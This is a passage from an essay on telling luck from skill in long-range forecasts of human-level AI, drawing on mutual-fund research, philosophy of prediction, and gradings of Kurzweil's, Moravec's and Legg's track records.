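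The assumption of independence causes a more serious problem. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the 65 people belong to 13 circles of five, and everyone in a circle names the same date. Luck still produces 13 hits on average, but they now come in groups of five. Only four circles need to be right to produce 20 or more hits, so the chance of that rises from 2.6% to 25%. It also becomes more likely that nobody is right. With the strict one-year window, the chance of at least one hit falls from 93% to 41%.

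Even if forecasters had never heard of one another, their successes would not be fully independent, because the same arrival date determines whether each of them was right. If dates around 2030 were popular for some poor reason and human-level AI happened to arrive then, many forecasters would be right at once. Twenty correct forecasts would be strong evidence that the popular decade was the right one, but much weaker evidence that twenty forecasters, or even ten, had good reasons for choosing it.

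### How fund researchers separate luck from skill

Investors face the same problem with fund managers. Among thousands of managers, some beat the market by luck, and theirs are the funds people recommend. Researchers have spent decades trying to work out how many managers are skilled, with far better data than anyone has on AI forecasters.

Researchers usually measure a fund by its alpha, the return it earns above that of a comparable passively managed portfolio. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated the after-cost alphas of 2,076 American stock funds between 1975 and 2006. They called a fund skilled if its true alpha was above zero and unskilled if it was below. The rest had zero alpha, meaning that their managers picked stocks just well enough to cover their costs.

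To find the size of each group, Barras and colleagues began with the unremarkable funds. For each fund, they calculated a p-value, the probability that a zero-alpha fund would have a record at least that far from zero in either direction. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of very good and very bad funds cluster near 0, so nearly every fund with a p-value above 0.6 must be a zero-alpha fund. In the paper's worked example, about 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6. Since about 40% of zero-alpha funds should fall in that range, zero-alpha funds must make up about 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of all funds.

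With the real data, Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha. They then looked for funds with outstandingly good records, using a threshold that about one zero-alpha fund in ten would pass by luck. They found 170, or 8.2% of all funds. Luck alone would have produced 7.6%. The remaining 0.6% is about 12 funds, too few to distinguish statistically from none. So an investor who picked at random from the 170 had about a 7% chance of getting a skilled fund.

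The same method gave a very different result for the start of 1990, when Barras and colleagues would have classed 14.4% of funds as skilled. By the end of 2006 there were far more funds, the new ones were mostly mediocre or worse, and the older ones had lost their advantage. A good record was therefore weaker evidence of skill in 2006, because a smaller share of funds were skilled.

A more extreme record was sometimes better evidence of skill. When each five-year period was treated separately, 2.4% of the funds showed skill, and these had the very best results. About a quarter of the funds that passed the ordinary threshold were skilled, compared with about half of those that passed a threshold four times as strict.

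Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, simulated fund returns without skill and compared them with the real returns. They took 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that no fund truly beat or trailed its benchmark. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and measured every fund's alpha again, doing this 10,000 times. Any alphas that appeared in these simulations were due to luck. The table gives alphas divided by their margin of error, which stops funds with short or erratic histories from dominating the results.

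| Position among the funds | Luck only | Real funds after fees | Real funds before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Middle | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the best real funds did about as well as the luckiest imaginary ones, and the rest did worse than imaginary funds of the same rank. Before fees, the real funds' returns were more spread out than luck could easily explain, so some managers had skill and others had negative skill. The amount of skill was modest, since Fama and French estimated that only about 2.3% of managers beat their benchmark by more than 2.5% a year before fees. The difference from luck was not overwhelming either. In about 8% of the luck-only runs, the 95th percentile was at least as high as the real one.

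Fama and French used the same months for every fund in a given run, which preserved the funds' tendency to rise and fall together. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) uses British funds to compare this method with one that ignores that tendency. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to do better than luck under the method that ignores it, and all of them failed under the method that preserves it. This is the same effect as in the 13 circles of forecasters. Barras and colleagues could treat their funds as nearly independent because the average correlation between two funds was only 0.08 after they removed the movements of the market. Predictions by AI forecasters who had all read Moravec are probably much more correlated.

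Later researchers have challenged both studies for finding too little skill. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) reports simulations in which the method of Barras and colleagues classed 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having none. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) found that the Fama and French test often missed skill because its simulations exaggerated how lucky funds with short histories could be. A rival test from 2006 found outperformers even where there were none. Harvey and Liu's corrected version of the Fama and French test found more evidence of skill than the original but less than the 2006 test.

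So experts with decades of monthly returns from thousands of funds still disagree about how much skill there is. Nobody should expect 65 forecasts of a single event to settle the question. Even a full count of exactly 13 hits would be only weak evidence that all the forecasters had been guessing.

### The visitor to the casino

A woman walks into a casino, sees a player roll a double six, and concludes that he must have been playing for a long time. Scientific American uses this story to explain a mistake that the philosopher Ian Hacking called the inverse gambler's fallacy. The chance of a double six is 1 in 36 on every roll, so she can't infer from seeing one how many rolls came before it.

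*The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) is about cosmology. The physicist John Wheeler had suggested that our universe is the latest in a long series, which seemed to explain how one of them came to suit life. Hacking thought that people who argued this way were making the visitor's mistake. According to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, the philosopher Roger White later made the charge in more detail, against multiverse theories in general. The objection is that extra universes make it more likely that some universe suits life, but no more likely that this one does.

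McGrath (1988), in *The inverse gambler's fallacy and cosmology*, replied to Hacking the following year, and philosophers have debated the issue since. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, examined two comparable problems in which the disputed inference seems sound, at least at first sight. A common reply to the charge is that we could never have found ourselves in a universe without life, so we are not like a visitor who wanders in at a random moment.

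We can apply this reply to the casino example. Suppose the woman waits outside, and a doorman fetches her only if the player rolls a double six. The chance that the doorman comes is 3% if the player rolls once and 94% if he rolls a hundred times. If the doorman comes, she has good evidence of a long game, with a likelihood ratio of about 34 for a hundred rolls over one.

Somebody who has followed Kurzweil since 1999 would have seen him proved right or wrong. Like the visitor who wanders in, he commits the fallacy if he sees Kurzweil proved right and concludes that there must have been many other forecasters. Most of us are more like the woman waiting outside, because we notice a forecaster only after he seems to have been right, so we can reasonably suspect that there were many others.

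Having more forecasters makes it more likely that somebody will be right, but it doesn't change Kurzweil's own chance of being right without skill, which stays at 20% in the base example. That is why the probability of skill didn't fall when the pool grew from 1,000 to 10,000. Sceptics make a related mistake if they conclude that Kurzweil's hit was luck because dozens of people were guessing.

We can use this reasoning without settling the argument about universes, because we can look up many of the other forecasters. Cosmologists have to infer other universes from the one they can see.

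### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg published their dates for human-level AI long before anyone could check them, and it seems obvious that they deserve more credit than someone who explains its arrival afterwards. Philosophers call the former "prediction" and the latter "accommodation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it.

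Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism with an example. Someone watches 99 coin tosses, reads the results back, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. The people Maher asked gave this about a 50% chance. Someone else writes down all 100 results in advance, with heads for the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. People are then almost certain that the 100th will be heads. Both have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, but only the one who wrote the results down in advance has given us any reason to think he has a reliable method.

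Maher also used a real case, Dmitri Mendeleev's 1871 prediction of three undiscovered elements from gaps in his periodic table. Other chemists were sceptical, but the Royal Society gave him a medal after two of the three were found, four years before the third. His table had begun with 62 elements, and Maher argued that a rise from 62 to 64 could not explain such a large change in opinion, so chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the last two. If so, two hits raised their confidence in his method, and therefore in his next prediction, whereas none of the AI forecasters has yet had a hit on human-level AI.

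Howson and Franklin responded in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism* (1991) with a simpler analysis of the coin tosses. As Howson restates it in *Reply to Hudson* (2007), someone who reads back 99 results will get them right whether or not he has a reliable method, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who predicts them by guesswork has one chance in 2^99 of getting them all right, so the ratio is enormous. But Howson and Franklin denied that Mendeleev's case works like this. His theory implied the missing elements no matter when anyone thought of it, and chemists had no other explanation for them, so their discovery strongly supported the theory whether it came before or after them.

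The publication date of an AI forecast matters when we are judging the forecaster. If Moravec drew his price line in 1988, its success can be evidence that he knew how to forecast, but someone who draws the same line today gets no such credit. On Howson and Franklin's account, the date matters less when we are judging the argument itself.

White defends a strong form of predictivism, in which prediction usually counts for more even to someone who fully understands the theory and all the evidence for it. This implies that a reader who has studied every one of Moravec's charts should still give them extra weight because of their age. *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, by contrast, argues that Maher never identified a scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

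Howson adds an objection that raises the problem of the pool again. If enough computers each print a different sequence of heads and tails, one of them is certain to match all 99 tosses, but nobody would think that computer could predict coin tosses. So a perfect prediction doesn't establish that a method is reliable when we were already sure that no reliable method exists.

It would take 2^99 computers, or about 6 × 10^29, each guessing a different sequence, to guarantee a match for 99 coin tosses. If all eight billion people on Earth guessed, the chance that even one of them would be right is about one in 10^20. We could search the whole world for a person with a perfect record and still be amazed to find one. But with a chance hit rate of one in five, a search through only 65 AI forecasters should turn up about 13 lucky ones. The search matters less when the record is long and improbable,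 and it matters a lot when the record is a single hit on one date.

Maher pointed out that his conclusion can fail if what we see depends on the result. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin 100 times in secret. If the last toss is heads, he shows us someone reading results back, and if it is tails, he shows us someone predicting. A person we see correctly predict 99 tosses and then say heads is certain to be wrong. Nobody arranges AI forecasts this way, but the example shows why an early publication date isn't enough by itself. A forecaster who published in 1999 couldn't adjust his date to fit the result, but readers who know the result can still choose the definition, the window and the date they credit him with. Each of those choices makes the prediction partly an accommodation.

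Accommodation also has one advantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that when someone builds a theory around existing data, we have less reason to suspect that the data were manipulated or invented. A scientist who has made a public prediction may be tempted to find what he predicted. Whether human-level AI has arrived is partly a matter of judgement, so a forecaster with a famous date has a reason to announce its arrival early, and his admirers have a reason to agree. Kurzweil's bet limits this danger because judges, not Kurzweil, decide the outcome.

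## Checking the rest of the forecaster's record

In the base example, one hit raises the probability that a forecaster has skill from 5% to 14%. His other predictions can move it much further in either direction, because the likelihood ratios of independent predictions multiply. Each hit multiplies the odds by 3, and each miss halves them (0.4 / 0.8).

Suppose he made ten such predictions and three came true. If we hear only about those three, the odds rise by a factor of 3³, or 27, and a 5% prior becomes 59%. If we also hear about the seven misses, the factor is 27 / 2⁷, or about 0.21, and the same prior falls to 1%. With these hit rates, a forecaster has to be right about 39% of the time before his full record helps him. So a scorer needs a complete list of his predictions, drawn up without regard to which came true.

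A high percentage of correct predictions isn't enough, since anyone can raise it by predicting what most people already expect. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled public bets. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded well-known futurists' predictions in 2022, points out that Caplan mostly takes the safe side of bets that other people have worded rashly. In one he offered odds of 1 to 100. In another he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Caplan is clearly good at spotting a bad bet, but someone who bets this way will never be the first to foresee a big change.

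### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Kurzweil has by far the longest list of predictions among the three praised forecasters. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail, and he has graded the 2009 chapter himself. In January 2010 he told a blogger that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, calculated that these two groups made up 94.4% of the total.

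By October the list had grown to 147. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%, the figure his admirers quote.

Few outsiders would grade Kurzweil's predictions as generously as he did. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their blouses. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and rated this "essentially correct" after counting the printer on the desk and remarking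 that new chips contained several computers each.

Rennie suggests checking whether a loose reading of a prediction was already true when the prediction was made. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. A defender could say that they did disappear, into phones and other gadgets, but people in that audience already had such phones in their pockets. If the loose reading was already true, a forecaster without skill would also have scored a hit, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

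Kurzweil has reasonable objections too. He complains that his critics cite his predictions selectively. One of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones but left out nearly all the rest, which is as misleading as quoting only the accurate ones. He also objects that "commonly used" doesn't mean used by everybody, and that his book dated its predictions by decade rather than by year.

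Kurzweil's main argument is about predictions that come true late. He writes that when he makes a prediction, critics tell him that he is off by decades or centuries, or that it will never happen, not that he is off by a few years. In a film he made, a computer called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Mitchell Kapor wins his bet with Kurzweil, but it passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

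This is a good argument against Kapor. Someone who thought a pass was centuries away gave 2033 a far smaller probability than Kurzweil did, and should lose much more credit if a pass happens that year. But if human-level AI arrived in 2033, two other rivals, Dani Eder and Nick Bostrom, would have come closer than Kurzweil.

Lateness also explains little of the 86%. Without the 12 essentially correct predictions, Kurzweil would still have given himself 78%.

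### From 86% down to 7%

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same predictions into 172 statements and asked readers of LessWrong and of a futurology forum to rate each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work, each in a different random order so that those who didn't finish wouldn't all skip the same statements. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website where volunteers earn points for good works, was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

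In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions, which were for 2019, and they did much worse than the ten-year ones. Thirty-four people rated 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the ratings were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

Luu started with the 86% figure, which Diamandis had supported with a link to a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the version of the list that was online at the time and found that four of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct, or 7%.

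| Scorer | Predictions scored | Year they were for | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 | 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 | Mostly 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

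Where the columns for right and wrong fall short of 100%, the rest were undecided or only partly right.

The 86% and 7% figures cover different sets of predictions. About three in five items on the Wikipedia list are predictions for 2019, which Kurzweil couldn't have graded in 2010, and several others come from his 1990 book. Luu's result shows that Diamandis linked to a list that doesn't support his claim, but Luu didn't regrade the 147 predictions that Kurzweil graded.

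Luu also used much stricter rules. He gave no partial credit, so a prediction with several parts counted as right only if every part was right. Kurzweil had written that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were in very wide use by then, but Luu marked the prediction wrong because genetic algorithms were not. He also left out claims he considered undefined, such as those about how many calculations a computer could perform per second.

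If we count only "true" as right, the 2019 figure from Armstrong's volunteers drops from 24% to 12%, which isn't far from Luu's. Luu also averages the ratings for each statement, which leaves only 3 of the 105 statements as true, and he suggests that 3% is a better reading than 12%. But averaging moves every statement on which the volunteers disagreed towards the middle of the scale, so the share rated plainly false also shrinks, from 52% to 30%. Among statements rated clearly true or false, 19% are true without averaging and 9% with it.

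Luu's stronger complaint about the 2009 ratings is that volunteers could skip statements and each statement got only about three ratings on average, so a few people's opinions count for a lot. Luu himself marked the predictions alone and knew whose they were. He also left three items unchecked because he thought Kurzweil's accuracy was already too low for them to matter. A scorer shouldn't do this, though Luu estimates that counting every arguable omission would raise the figure only to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

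None of the lists is complete. The Wikipedia list, for example, omits one of Kurzweil's successes and one of his failures. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion before the end of the decade, and one did in 1997. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, but by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. He pushed that date back 18 years over a period of 15 years, so he doesn't always keep his dates as steady as he has kept his date for human-level AI.

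So the 86% is far too high, and no later scorer has come near it. It is harder to judge how bad 42%, 24% or 7% are without knowing how often a guesser would be right. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but when a commenter asked him what the chance rate was and how he had calculated it, nobody could say. Some of the predictions are so specific that a guesser would rarely get them right, while others are nearly certain. The 2020 volunteers gave their best average mark to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Luu also found that the correct predictions on his list were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth, while the exciting ones failed.

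The best baseline for Kurzweil's predictions would be what other people thought of them in 1999. One of Armstrong's readers remembered reading the book in high school when it came out and marking in the margin whether they agreed with each prediction, and offered to look for the copy. We could learn more about Kurzweil's skill from a few dozen such copies than from another round of grading.

Another reader thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including translation and speech recognition. This could matter because human-level AI depends largely on software. But the reader noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and someone who divides a long list of predictions by subject will usually find a subject on which the forecaster did well.

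### Ten predictions about one chip

If we treated Armstrong's 172 statements as independent and used the hit rates from the base example, the first group's ratings would multiply the odds that Kurzweil has skill by more than 40 billion, and the second group's would divide them by about 80,000. Both groups rated the same statements about the same year and disagreed only moderately, so something must be wrong with the calculation. The 20% hit rate for chance is a guess, but treating each statement as a separate trial is the larger error.

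A forecaster who expects faster chips can predict faster laptops, faster supercomputers, and better speech recognition, translation and computer graphics, because these run on faster machines. If chips do get faster, most of these predictions come true together. If ten predictions are certain to either all come true or all fail, ten hits are worth a factor of 3, the same as one hit, whereas ten independent hits would be worth 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A commenter on Armstrong's results noted that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together.

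Real predictions are usually related without being identical. The commenter noted that the speed of a single processor stopped keeping up with the speed of supercomputers, so that even two claims about computing power could come apart. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what a group of related predictions is worth. If there are n of them and the average correlation between their results is r, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

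n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), ten of them give as much information about him as 2.7 independent ones. A hundred or a thousand give about as much as 3.3, so past a certain point we learn almost nothing new about him by checking more.

Misses also come in groups, and correcting for that helps Kurzweil. The 34 volunteers of 2020 agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, and they called all five false. Two were that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that these images could fool a person about whether somebody was really in the room. The other three concerned a simulated sense of touch, which Kurzweil expected to be fully convincing and popular for medical examinations and sex. All five depend on very good virtual reality, so anyone who was wrong about that in 1999 would get all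 five wrong.

The way a scorer divides the text has a similar effect. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong listed these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gives Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only interesting claim failed. Another commenter described the opposite case, in which three statements depend on a fourth. If the fourth is wrong, a critic can count four misses while the author counts one.

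A scorer can deal with this by grouping predictions by what they depend on before marking them, then giving each group one mark. For Kurzweil, the groups might be computing power, virtual reality, biology, self-driving vehicles, language software and the economy. That makes about six trials instead of 172, which is too few to say much about his skill but closer to the amount of evidence he has provided.

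### Legg's proto-AGI

Legg's record is short, but it includes a prediction with an earlier deadline than his famous one. In a blog post on the last day of 2011, he kept his date for human-level AI unchanged and wrote that he also expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". He described a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learnt rather than programmed, that could also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

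The deadline was therefore the end of 2019. Researchers had achieved nearly everything on the list by then, but in separate systems.

| Criterion | State at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Basic vision | Met: neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs |
| Basic sound processing | Met: learned speech recognition was in everyday use |
| Basic movement control | Met, mostly in simulation; OpenAI had also trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube |
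| Basic language | Met: OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs |
| Essentially learnt | Met for each of these |
| Simple problems, including new ones | Partly met, within narrow settings |
| All of it in one system | Not met |

The closest thing to a combined system may have been an agent that DeepMind, Legg's own company, described in 2017. It saw a simulated room, moved around in it and followed typed instructions, including some with word combinations that weren't in its training. But it couldn't hear, and its simulated world was very small.

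Legg wrote of "a system", so the prediction as he worded it was a miss. When LessWrong readers revisited it, one said that as far as he knew nobody had tried to combine all the abilities. Another thought that somebody who tried really hard could have done so in 2019. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that played video games, described pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Two readers took it as fulfilling the prediction, though it could not process sound and came more than two years after the deadline.

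Kurzweil would call this prediction essentially correct and count it as a hit. Luu, who marks a prediction wrong if any part of it fails, would count it as a miss. With the base example's rates, a hit triples the odds that Legg has skill and a miss halves them. That difference matters more than the factor of 1.4 by which those odds would rise if human-level AI arrived in the decade he favoured.

A fair scorer should record a miss and note how close it was. Most researchers in 2011 would have been surprised to learn how much of the list neural networks would cover by 2019, and surprise among informed people is the best evidence that a forecast was hard. But we can't turn that surprise into a likelihood ratio without someone else's forecast for the same list.

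### Moravec's household robots

Moravec gave dates for his four generations of robots, and two of those dates have passed. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 mobile robots as big as people would do simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. He expected the next generation, which would be trainable, about ten years later.

By 2010, shops had been selling small robot vacuum cleaners for eight years, and some hospitals used wheeled robots to deliver supplies, but each machine did only one job. For about $400,000, researchers could buy Willow Garage's PR2, a roughly human-sized robot that could attempt several. In a well-known demonstration that year, a PR2 took about 25 minutes to fold each towel. The 2010 forecast was therefore a miss, though he deserves some credit for the vacuuming and the deliveries. The 2020 forecast was a clearer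 miss, because by then nobody was selling even the first generation as he had described it.

With these two added, Moravec's record on forecasts that have come due is two hits and four misses. Both hits are about the price of computing and come from the same line on the same chart. All four misses are about what machines would be able to do.

The misses also affect how to score his date of 2028. Human reasoning came last in his sequence of generations. If a program that can do most desk work arrives in 2028 while robots still struggle to dust, he will have been right about the year but wrong about the sequence. He could have made a better guess, since he had observed in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. A scorer who gives Moravec credit for the year should list the sequence as a separate prediction.

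### Scoring people chosen for other reasons

If long-range forecasters in general did badly, we should use a lower prior for each of them. To check how they did, a scorer needs forecasters who didn't become known for being right. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, and Luu each tried to find some and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky chose to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "big three" and looked up who they were. Readers admired them for their stories, so he had the research group Arb search only their non-fiction. In about eight weeks, Arb went through 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' published non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find. Contractors marked hundreds of these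 as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated each for difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

The table gives Karnofsky's figures for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Many of the original predictions had no date, so Arb generally assumed the author's average horizon for those. The last column covers predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, excluding ambiguous ones.

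| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the ambiguous | Right, if ambiguous counts as wrong | Difficult ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. Asimov also expected, wrongly, that ground traffic would float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid and Heinlein unserious, and that the three together had done about as well as you would expect from thoughtful people making a modest effort. He admits that he has no benchmark for what counts as good and that he based this judgment on reading the predictions.

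Luu took his names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out six, mostly because he couldn't find predictions to grade, and several others made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score. He gave percentages with some confidence to only two futurists besides Kurzweil. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998). For the inventors Buckminster Fuller and Jacque Fresco and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, Luu found no correct predictions among the few whose dates had passed.

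Some of the gap between 3% and 47% comes from differences in scoring. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. Arb also gave credit for statements Luu wouldn't call predictions. One was that computers "may well" be used to their fullest to foster creativity, which can't be false. Another was a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, which Arb scored "unambiguously right".

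The forecasters themselves also differ. Luu concedes that even after correcting for near misses, the three novelists did considerably better than his futurists. Perhaps this is because of how each group became known. A novelist is free to write in an essay that progress will be slow, and Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's hits were predictions of slow progress. Professional futurists have more reason to promise enormous changes, and Luu's group promised a great many.

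Neither sample is quite as free of bias as its author hoped. Clarke is famous partly for being right about communications satellites, which he proposed in 1945, and one of the hits that Karnofsky quotes is about them. Wikipedia's list selects for fame, which isn't the same as accuracy but may be correlated with boldness. Arb's scorers also rated difficulty after they knew the outcomes, when it is hard to remember what once looked unlikely.

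Karnofsky and Luu also both wanted the answer to decide how seriously to take current forecasts about AI. Karnofsky had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and Luu accuses him of rounding up at every step. Somebody with no stake in the question could repeat both studies using one set of rules. To check the graders, they could give half of them each prediction with its meaning reversed. If 40% of the graders who see a prediction call it true, and 75% of those who see its opposite call that true, the results depend a good deal on the graders' tendency to agree with whatever they are shown.

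These results included few good forecasters, so Luu picked others from memory, which he admits is a biased source. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge at 4.5 out of 9. Luu doubts that this was a lucky streak, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu had noticed him. This is the right kind of test, because selection may explain much of the hit that first drew our attention to a forecaster but doesn't affect the predictions that come due afterwards.

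### Whether good forecasters stay good

The Good Judgment Project ran this test on thousands of people. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it from 2011 as part of a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, such as elections, wars and prices, and received Brier scores. At the end of each year, the project labeled the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and tracked their accuracy the following year.

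If the scores had been pure luck, about 2% of the superforecasters would have qualified again. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock reports that about 70% did, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was about 0.65. The 70% somewhat overstates individual ability, because the project put superforecasters on teams together, which made them more accurate. Even so, luck can't explain so large a gap, and nobody has comparable evidence of skill for any of the AI forecasters.

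The scores could reveal skill because each was an average over many questions. If every volunteer answered 100 equally informative questions a year (an illustrative figure), a correlation of 0.65 between yearly averages would imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between a person's accuracy on one question and on another. Someone who tried to pick a superforecaster from a single good answer would have done hardly better than by picking at random.

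The test also covers only the near future, because questions could be scored only if they closed during the tournament, and most closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research on political and economic experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Luu quotes Tetlock as saying there is no evidence that such forecasters can predict anything ten years out beyond the very obvious, apart from "the odd lucky hits" that must occur when many people make many forecasts.

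Luu thinks this may be too pessimistic about technology. Nobody could have foreseen the chain of accidents that set off the Arab Spring, but somebody in 1980 could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster. Moravec's success in predicting the price of computing fits that view. Human-level AI is harder to predict because it depends partly on a trend and partly on discoveries that nobody had made when these forecasters wrote. A tournament that asked thirty-year questions about such things in 1999 could not be scored until 2029, and its organisers would have to wait until 2059 to learn whether the winners could repeat their success.

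## Crediting the compute argument apart from the date

Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and about ten other forecasters all argued from the falling price of computing. The number of forecasters who used this argument is larger than the number of dates any one of them gave for human-level AI, so we can try to judge the argument separately from the dates.

### Adding up the users' results

The simplest way is to treat every use of the argument as a trial. At the base example's rates, each hit multiplies the odds that the method works by 3, and each miss multiplies them by 0.5. Suppose seven people used it, and two scored hits while five missed (the numbers are illustrative). The combined factor is

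3² × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.28

and someone who gave the method an even chance of working should now give it 22%.

Applying the same calculation to the fifteen hardware-based forecasts in the pool shows that the calculation is flawed. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, five of the forecasts are hits and ten are misses, for a factor of 0.24. If it arrives in 2038, up to seven are hits, and the factor is about 8.5. An eight-year delay would turn fairly good evidence against the hardware-based method into good evidence for it, even though the forecasts would be the same.

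The calculation goes wrong because it treats these as fifteen separate trials. The forecasters extrapolated the same trend in chips, and they took their estimates of the brain from one another or from the same few facts about neurons. Suppose that in the example of seven, the two people with hits had used one brain estimate and the five with misses had used another. There would effectively be two trials, and the factor would be 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, which is slightly in the method's favour. If we assume less extremely that the seven results have a correlation of 0.5, a formula from survey statistics makes them worth about 1.75 independent results. The factor then rises from 0.28 to roughly 0.73, which is weaker evidence against the method.

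Admirers of the method make the same mistake in the other direction if they count hits that share one brain estimate as separate successes.

### The links in the argument

We can learn more by taking the argument apart. A hardware-based forecaster needs four things: the rate at which computing gets cheaper, the power of the brain, the amount somebody will spend on one machine, and the time it will take to find the right software. The date then follows by arithmetic. On Moravec's price line, where the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, the sum is

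date = today + 5 × log₁₀(power needed / power the budget buys today) + delay for software

Each factor of ten in the brain estimate or the budget therefore moves the date by five years.

The hardware trend is the best-supported part of the argument, and Moravec's two correct predictions about the price of computing were about this trend. The brain estimate is much weaker. In 1988 Moravec put it at 10^13 operations per second. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kurzweil was using 2 × 10^16 in 2001, which is 2,000 times as much and would put the date more than sixteen years later on Moravec's line. Better neuroscience hasn't settled the figure. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^17, which gives a twenty-year range of dates on the same line.

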